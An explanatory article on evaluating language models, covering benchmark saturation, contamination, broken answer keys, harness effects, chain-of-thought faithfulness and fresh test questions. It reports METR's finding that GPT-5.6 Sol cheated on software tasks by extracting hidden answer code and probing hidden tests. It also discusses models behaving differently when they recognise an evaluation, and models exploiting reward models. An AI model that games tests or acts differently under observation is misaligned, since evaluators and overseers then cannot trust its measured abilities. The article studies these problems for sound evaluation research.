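# Adversarial Tests and Written Reasoning as Alternatives to Fixed Benchmarks for Language Models

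## What do fixed benchmarks, adversarial tests and written reasoning each measure?

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It can also answer questions, solve mathematics problems and write code, but researchers cannot easily predict which of these tasks a given model will do well. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in an introduction to the subject that researchers therefore have to evaluate the model.

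Most published comparisons of language models use a fixed benchmark, which is a set of questions with an answer key that stays the same for every model tested. Critics argue that its scores are misleading or no longer distinguish between the best models, and propose two other kinds of evidence. One is adversarial evaluation, which tests models on questions that a person or program has sought out because models fail them. The other assesses the reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

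### How a fixed benchmark produces a score

MMLU, a popular benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from professional exams in subjects that range from law to computer science. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. To test a model on either, engineers use software called a harness. The harness places each question in a prompt, the full text that the model receives, including any instructions and worked examples. It then extracts the final answer from the model's output and compares it with the answer key.

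The prompt specifies where the model should put its answer, so that the answer is easy to find. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on training the model of that name, describes the usual arrangement. In mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a box, and software checks it with a simple rule. In programming, the software runs the model's code against prepared test cases.

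The rest is arithmetic. In the notation of *SSP-Bench* (2026), a paper on safety, security and privacy tests, Eval(m, x) equals 1 if model m gives an acceptable response to prompt x, and 0 if it does not. The model's score is the average over all N prompts:

score(m) = [Eval(m, x₁) + Eval(m, x₂) + … + Eval(m, x_N)] / N

A model that gives 870 acceptable responses out of 1,000 scores 87%, and sorting the models by score gives a ranking. If "acceptable" means only that the final answer matches the key, regardless of the reasoning, the score is final-answer accuracy.

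A benchmark score depends on the model, the prompt and the harness together. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.9% on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, when the harness counted each attempt separately. The model scored 86.7% on the same questions when the harness took the majority answer among 16 attempts. CSET warns that the wording of the prompt can also shift results a great deal, which gives developers a reason to tune it.

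Fixed benchmarks are popular partly because running one takes hardly any human labour, although writing one may take many hours. The questions also stay the same, so a developer can compare this year's score with last year's or with a rival's. According to CSET, this is why benchmark results usually come first in announcements of new models.

Comparisons between models on a fixed benchmark can still fail. Saturation occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum that testers can no longer reliably tell them apart. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain the test questions or close copies of them. A benchmark may also have poor construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users think it measures. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this last problem with questions from well-known benchmarks.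 One MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a model that has stored the definition can retrieve it. A question from another benchmark asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and a model can answer it from the association between "people" and "populated areas". The paper reserves the word "reasoning" for cases in which the model must search through intermediate steps, choosing each step and when to stop based on what came before. A correct answer gets the same mark of 1 whether the model found it by retrieval, association or search.

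### Where written reasoning comes from

A model's trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. The practice of eliciting it with examples goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They put a handful of solved problems, usually eight, before each new question and included the intermediate steps, whereas ordinary prompting shows only the answers. The models then wrote their own steps. On GSM8K this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models, while small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompting.

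Wei and colleagues also ran two controls, one in which the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning steps and one in which it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than ordinary prompting, so the gain seems to have come from writing meaningful steps first. These results don't show that any particular sentence describes what the model computed. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but said in the same sentence that fully explaining the underlying computation remained an open question.

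Newer models need no worked examples to reason in writing. A reasoning model is a language model that produces reasoning text before its response by default. OpenAI's developer guide calls this text reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Developers train models to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and training makes those outputs more likely. The relevant version is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which cites DeepSeek-R1 as an influential example.

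For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the procedure ran as follows. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, with its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Each output earned a reward for a correct final answer and a reward of equal weight for keeping to the format. The training algorithm then compared each output's reward r with those of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

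If all 16 outputs keep to the format and 4 have the right answer, each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The calculation does not include the reasoning steps, so a trace with a false step and a right answer gets the same reward as a flawless one. DeepSeek chose this design because it wanted to leave the model free to find its own methods, and because it had observed that models in large-scale training learn to exploit a neural network that assigns the rewards.

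The traces grew longer and the scores rose, but the text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the company added conversational examples and another reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance.

Outsiders often cannot see the trace. Anthropic tells developers that its Claude models never return the raw chain of thought, only a summary, and may not return even that. Its earlier guide, *extended thinking*, mentions preventing misuse as a benefit of summaries. OpenAI provides the raw traces of its freely downloadable gpt-oss models, but says in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that the models it hosts will not offer this for the time being. Such restrictions limit research. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons,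 Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, was meant to grade raw traces, so it could include only models whose raw traces the researchers could obtain.

### One problem under three tests

Consider a short problem. A shelf holds 9 jars. A shopkeeper adds 2 boxes of jars, with 2 jars in each box. How many jars does the shelf hold now? The key has 13. Suppose that a model writes this trace and then answers 13:

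*The shelf starts with 9 jars. To find the number of new jars, add the number of boxes to the number of jars in a box: 2 + 2 = 4. The total is 9 + 4 = 13.*

A fixed benchmark gives the model full marks even though its second step is wrong. The model added when it should have multiplied, and its answer is right only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 happen to be equal. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which the model LaMDA had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found two in which the reasoning was faulty and the answer was right by coincidence. That is a small sample from one 2022 model on school arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of the rate for current models or harder problems.

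A variant is a question made from an existing one by a controlled change, such as new numbers or an added irrelevant sentence. If the question is changed to 3 boxes of 5 jars, the right answer becomes 24, but a model that adds boxes to jars instead of multiplying will answer 17. The model scored 1 on the original question and scores 0 on the variant, so the tester finds the fault without reading the trace. The inference is less direct across a whole benchmark. *SSP-Bench* cautions that if models rank differently on new questions than on old ones, the disagreement alone does not show whether the models or the construction of the tests caused it.

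An adversarial tester keeps changing a question until the model fails. She might add that 4 of the jars are blue, which leaves the right answer at 13, and keep the sentence only if the model then gets the answer wrong, for example by subtracting 4. *The Vulnerability of Language Model Benchmarks* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singh, 2024) defines an adversarial example as a slightly changed input x′ = x + δ, with δ below some small bound, for which the model's output differs from its output on x. This definition suits the added sentence about blue jars but not new numbers, which should change a good model's output. A failure found this way proves that the model has a weakness, but it doesn't show how often the model fails on ordinary questions, because the tester chose the question because the model fails on it.

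A person who reads the trace spots the wrong rule without asking a second question, but she cannot tell whether the rule produced the 13. The model may have reproduced the answer from its training data, or multiplied correctly and written a bad explanation. If it then answers 24 on the variant, she has more reason to suspect that the rule didn't produce the 13.

### Four properties of a trace

"Good reasoning" can therefore mean several things, which researchers name separately. Soundness means that the steps of a trace are correct and follow from one another; Nwadike and colleagues call this validity. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the trace. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer. Faithfulness is how closely the trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

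The jar trace is legible and leads to 13 without a gap, but it is unsound, and its faithfulness is unknown. These invented traces for the same problem show that each property can hold when the other three fail. In the first three, the model has recalled 13 from its training data.

| Only this holds | The trace | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | "2 × 2 = 4", in a code that the reader does not know | Unreadable; the addition to 9 is missing; the answer came from memory |
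| Legibility | "Nine jars and two boxes always make 13." | False; no working; the answer came from memory |
| Coverage | Both correct steps among several false ones, all in code | Unreadable; partly false; the answer came from memory |
| Faithfulness | "New jars = boxes + jars per box", in code, from a model that did use this rule | Unreadable; a false rule; the final addition is missing |

Emmons and colleagues define legibility and coverage so that a confused trace that explores wrong paths can count as fully legible, and a trace in a foreign language can have full coverage if an expert finds every necessary step after translating it. They apply these definitions with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

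Faithfulness is harder to measure because it depends on how the written reasoning relates to the model's computation, which nobody can yet fully interpret. Emmons and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot measure it directly. As an indirect test, Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. Another indirect test, the hint test, adds a clue to the prompt and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the clue when the model follows it.

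Two of a model's abilities could distort such evidence. Controllability is how well a model can shape the wording or content of its trace when told to. Evaluation awareness is how well it can recognize that it is probably being tested. A model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it, which CSET compares to what Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests.

### Replacement or supplement

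Some researchers want to replace fixed questions. Cao, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* that training keeps extending what models can do, while the need for efficiency limits the size of any test. They point to GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 74% to 95% within two years. Banerjee and colleagues write the benchmark score as B = P + ε, where P is true performance and ε is error, and argue that developers who optimise for B push it above P. The equation describes this concern but does not measure the size of the gap. They propose a stream of new tasks, which a consortium would renew every quarter.

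*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) says that developers may fit their models to a limited set of questions without noticing, and proposes tests that evolve with the models. *BeyondBench* (2025) argues that even unseen contest problems run out, and favours freshly generated problems with formal checks on the solutions. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) argues that saturation, contamination and marking that encourages guessing over admitting ignorance "defeat the very purpose" of static benchmarks as proxies for how models behave in practice.

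A program can mark newly generated questions by their final answers, just as it marks old ones, so none of this requires anyone to read a trace. Nwadike and colleagues argue separately for reading traces, because very different procedures can produce the same answer and a tester who sees only answers has little evidence of why a model succeeds or fails. They want evaluations to target faithfulness and soundness in their own right. They respond to the objection that traces may be unfaithful by arguing that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness rather than discard imperfect evidence. They also reject the suggestion that researchers should inspect the model's internal states instead, because outsiders can't access those states in many leading models. This last point is weaker because vendors often show only summaries and withhold the raw traces too.

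The weaker claim is that the newer methods should be used alongside fixed benchmarks. Banerjee and colleagues criticize benchmarks but still call them an important tool for measuring progress, and hold that no single method gives a comprehensive assessment. Nwadike and colleagues object to using final-answer accuracy "alone", which leaves room for it as one measure among several. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) calls for future benchmarks that examine the reasoning process more closely. Emmons and colleagues likewise present their scores for legibility and coverage as a complement to adversarial testing.

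Supplementing fixed benchmarks rather than replacing them can keep results comparable. CSET gives the example of Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put their own questions to two chatbots and vote for the better response. Developers find it harder to game than a fixed list of questions, but it is hard to know exactly what the models have been tested on.

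## When does a benchmark score stop being informative?

A benchmark score is informative if it helps a reader decide which of two models is better at a task, or how well one model does it. Saturation, contamination and weak construct validity can each make a score uninformative. The answer key may also be wrong, the result may depend on the test software as much as on the model, or the model may reach the right answer without using the ability being tested. These faults often occur together but need different remedies. For instance, adding questions can separate models whose scores are close, but it cannot correct errors in the answer key.

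### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both cases, testers cannot statistically tell the top models apart, but in stagnation those models are not yet close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice.

They also propose a saturation index between 0 and 1, which anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard. Let s₁ be the best model's score, s₅ the fifth-best model's score and n the number of questions. The calculation starts by replacing n with a smaller "effective" number of questions:

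n_eff = n^α, with α between 0 and 1 (the default is 0.5, the square root)

The next step is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, which is roughly how far the gap would vary by chance if the testers drew a different set of questions:

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff}

The gap divided by its standard error gives R, and R gives the index:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

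If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins, where an index from 0.7 up to 0.9 is "high" and one of at least 0.9 is "very high".

Suppose that the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions. The result depends almost entirely on α:

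| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.4 points | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.04 points | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.40 points | 4.94 | nearly 0 |

With α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary standard error for two independent scores. The 2-point lead is then almost five standard errors, far more than chance is likely to produce, so the leaderboard is not saturated at all. With α = 0.5, the formula treats the 10,000 questions as if they were 100, so the same lead looks like noise and the leaderboard is highly saturated.

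Akhtar and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full n would have given the largest ones very low indices. This makes the index easier to use across benchmarks of such different sizes, but it isn't evidence that 10,000 questions carry only as much information as 100. Similar questions do carry less information than unrelated ones, but the difference varies by benchmark, so a single exponent can't capture it.

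In the paper's sensitivity analysis, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin when α was changed from 0.5 to 1. With α = 0, 23.3% stayed, and with the top three models in place of the top five, 48.3% did. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring bin. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore fairly good evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but weak evidence that a particular benchmark is saturated.

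The bins also fit badly with the usual test of statistical significance, which Akhtar and colleagues cite. That test treats two scores as different at the 95% level if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A gap of that size gives an index of about 0.02, but their "high" bin starts at 0.7, where the gap is only 0.6 standard errors. Even Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that they count as able to separate models, has an R of only 1.23. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems. The index is 0.92 with α = 0.5, but it would be about 0.14 with α = 1, in the "low" bin, although the gap is only 1.4 ordinary standard errors. Someone who wants to know whether two particular models differ should look at the gap and its ordinary standard error, and preferably at which questions each model got right, since both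 answered the same ones.

The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the benchmark's ceiling, which means the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update the questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably stagnation.

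Despite these reservations, the survey by Akhtar and colleagues is the most systematic evidence on the subject. They applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found 29 at 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above. In a joint regression, age and size predicted the index most consistently, with higher indices for older benchmarks and lower indices for larger ones. The size result follows partly from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index for the same gap. Taken alone, the age trend is weak and not statistically significant. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those released within the past 24 months to 54.5% among those older than 60 months. The researchers suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target, though they say that their analysis does not identify the cause. A simpler possibility is that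 people wrote the older questions to challenge weaker models.

Several supposed safeguards showed no visible effect. Indices were similar for free-form and multiple-choice benchmarks, and for benchmarks with private and public test sets. Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. A private test set also protects against leaked questions, not against models improving at the task, so five models could still score 99% even if no questions leaked.

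### Contamination

Banerjee and colleagues define the contamination rate, CR, as the share of test questions that also occur in the training data. A simple model shows the effect on a score. Suppose that a model can solve 70% of unseen questions and recalls the answer to every leaked one. Its expected score is then:

score = 0.7 × (1 − CR) + CR

A contamination rate of 5% raises the score from 70% to 71.5%, and a rate of 20% raises it to 76%. Contamination distorts a ranking more if one developer's training data contain the questions and a rival's do not.

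Outsiders can seldom calculate the rate, because developers rarely publish their training data. Exact matching would also miss a reworded question or a discussion of its solution. The scale of the data makes accidental contamination likely too. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis by Balloccu and colleagues (2024), which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Testers usually lack the training data, so they look for indirect signs of contamination, such as lower accuracy on variants of the benchmark's questions or other new questions of the same kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions such a drop for GSM8K and concludes that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in that benchmark's scores.

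A more direct sign is that a model can recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a search for this in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark of 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and must write a change to the code. Automated tests that the model is not shown then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

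For each task, OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original programmer's fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details of the task out of another model, and could change its approach after each turn. A judge model graded how much new detail that model produced, and a second check guarded against cases where GPT-5 had given the answer away. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts presented as examples. All three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a prompt containing little more than a task's ID number.

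One task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning trace for the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that the developers might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A tester who saw only the passing result would have attributed it to ordinary programming skill. The trace is good evidence that the model had outside knowledge of the project, even if it doesn't describe everything that led to the answer.

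These findings show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to any model's score. OpenAI says that models are more likely to succeed on problems they saw in training, but does not say how much more likely. Contamination also does not require bad faith. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers work to improve on the same benchmark, they come to favour methods that suit it, which has much the same effect as a leak even if no question enters the training data.

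### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key rejects every correct answer to a share e of the questions, a perfect solver will score 1 − e. A plateau somewhat below 100% may therefore be due to errors in the key rather than the limits of the models. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this slowdown led OpenAI to audit the tasks as well as the models.

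The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve across 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description does not mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for behavior that the description does not ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

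OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to have faulty tests, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no correct solution could pass the tests for those 82 tasks, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%, only about 3 points above the best result at the time. But models with inside knowledge can pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests and contamination thus make each other worse, because when a test demands an unstated detail, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that can only program well.

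In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor built from programming projects in a similar way. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited this benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

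Other faults in SWE-Bench Pro raise the score. If tests check too little of the requested feature, an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Models also pass some tasks that the agents judged broken. If all 200 of those tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 72.6%, but the best scored 80.3%. Correcting the scores therefore requires repairing the tasks and running the models again, rather than adding a fixed number of points for bad tasks.

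OpenAI sells some of the models under test, so it has an interest in blaming their failures on the benchmark. But its findings are more credible because it published specific examples that outsiders can check, and because its second audit undermined a benchmark on which scores had been rising fast.

Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem even though their answers look more clear-cut. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, and OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on them. Comparing that score with an older model's score on the original problems would mix the models' progress with the effect of correcting the test.

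### Dependence on the test software

Even with sound questions and a correct key, the harness can change the score by more than the difference between two generations of models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The model has to find out by trial what each game's rules and goals are, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the benchmark gives two sets of results for the same model on the same games:

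| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference is in what carries over from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the history when a conversation grows long. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the one that scored 62.7%, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

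OpenAI had described these settings five weeks before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

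Both harnesses have reasonable uses. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future system with general intelligence should manage under those conditions. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers use. A company choosing a product will care more about results under customer settings, while a researcher who wants to separate the model from the software around it has reason to prefer the Standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, with labels.

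Scores from the two harnesses are not directly comparable. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW's own earlier coverage had made the comparison without a warning. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol, but the gap is 55 points rather than 92.

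Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated also depends on the harness. Astra's scores range from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which leaves hardly any room for a better model to score higher. With the Standard harness, they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Banerjee and colleagues describe how models did well on MNLI, an older test of whether one sentence follows from another, partly because certain words and sentence patterns tended to go with certain answers. A model that relies on overlapping words, for instance, might decide that "the judge phoned the baker" implies "the baker phoned the judge". If the test contains few such pairs, these mistakes will hardly lower the model's score. Multiple-choice tests can also allow shortcuts. Akhtar and colleagues cite Chandak and colleagues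 (2025), who found that models could pick the right option on some of these tests without reading the question.

Models that can run programs have more ways to avoid the task. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, found this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimates it from a fixed set of software tasks. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it put code into its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

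METR normally counts these cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If METR leaves them out, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

None of the three rules solves the problem. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not demonstrate. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. All three results also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

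METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks, and based this instead on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Weak construct validity

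A benchmark with none of these faults can still fail to support the conclusions people draw from it. Bean and colleagues examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each benchmark, a team of 29 experts recorded how its creators defined the ability they meant to measure, how they chose the questions and scored the answers, and what they claimed based on the results.

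Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined the ability they were meant to test, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. The definition of "harmlessness", for example, is contested because people disagree about what counts as harm. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. The lack of such estimates matters for saturation because a reader who sees two scores without any margin of error cannot tell whether the difference is meaningful.

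A benchmark's choice of questions can limit what its score shows, and the limits are easy to overlook. AIME, the mathematics competition used to test DeepSeek-R1-Zero, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a model's results on such problems would not predict its results on problems with larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions solely from readily available data.

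Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K in detail and judge it mostly favourably. Its scope is clearly stated, and its questions were newly written and went through a good deal of checking. But a correct answer requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and the benchmark does not measure these separately. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for school mathematics but are more doubtful when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

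One way to test a broad claim is to compare benchmarks. Results on two tests of reasoning should agree closely with each other (convergent validity) and less closely with results on a test of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 benchmarks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities.

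The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, including some of the most widely used. Many of its categories also require judgment, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the general finding that nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

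### When saturation means that models have mastered the task

A saturated benchmark may have simply done its job. If a test of school arithmetic is sound and every leading model scores 99%, the natural conclusion is that these models can do school arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself, and as a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery.

The index alone cannot separate the two cases, since MATH-500 and LiveBench both score above 0.9 on it. It helps to look also at how high the best models score. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared the index with the best score on benchmarks of different kinds. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of them were highly saturated. Majumdar attributes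 this difference to a limit in the task itself. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to determine its answer, whereas the quality of a story depends partly on the reader's taste, which no prompt can fully specify. The pattern fits this explanation, but noisy scoring could also make the best models' scores cluster below 100%.

A near-perfect score does not by itself show that a model has mastered a task. A tester would also want to know that the answer key is correct, that the model does as well on fresh questions, and that the questions cover the task. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known issue for MATH-500, so some of the 99% score on it may reflect recall. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath give more reason to trust the answer key behind GPT-6 Astra's 98%. ARC Prize says that Astra has met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, but does not claim that Astra has general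 intelligence, and notes that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world.

A benchmark cannot rank models that have all mastered it, but it may still be useful for other comparisons. A benchmark is saturated only relative to the best models of the day, so one on which five leading models tie at 99% can still show how much ability a model loses when its developer makes it smaller and cheaper.

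## What do new or altered questions reveal?

A high score on an old benchmark is easier to trust if the model does nearly as well on questions it cannot have seen. Testers can write new questions of the same kind, put new names and numbers into old ones, add an irrelevant sentence, or change a question so that the old method no longer solves it. Each kind of change can also lower scores for different reasons, even if the model didn't memorize the old questions.

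### Fresh questions of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and was asked to write a new one that takes a given number of steps, without using a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers cut these to 1,205 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

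The comparison is fair only if GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard. When people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set, GSM1k, may even be slightly easier.

The largest drops on GSM1k were 8%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve unseen problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

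If leaked questions caused these drops, models with larger drops should also assign higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test questions, since they would have trained on it. Zhang and colleagues found this relationship, but it was loose. One model trained on mathematical reasoning had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability but had almost no drop. They conclude that leaked questions are probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

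Questions stay new to a model only while they stay out of its training data. LiveBench's regular updates therefore draw on recent material, such as mathematics competitions and news articles. But if scores fall after an update, the new questions may be harder, so testers need to run the older models on them too. LLMEval-3 (2025) instead draws each test at random from a private bank of about 220,000 graduate-level questions. Random draws add noise. Two models that would each get 80% of the whole bank right can differ by 3.5 points by chance if each answers a different 1,000 questions. A private bank can also leak, because testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues kept some finished problems out of GSM1k for this reason.

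### New names and numbers

Writing new problems is slow, so in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned existing ones into templates. The jar problem, for example, would become "A shelf holds *a* jars. A shopkeeper adds *b* boxes with *c* jars in each", with the answer *a* + *b* × *c*. Each template sets a range for every number and any conditions needed for a sensible answer, such as that a division leaves no remainder. The researchers made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each, which gave 50 parallel tests of 100 questions.

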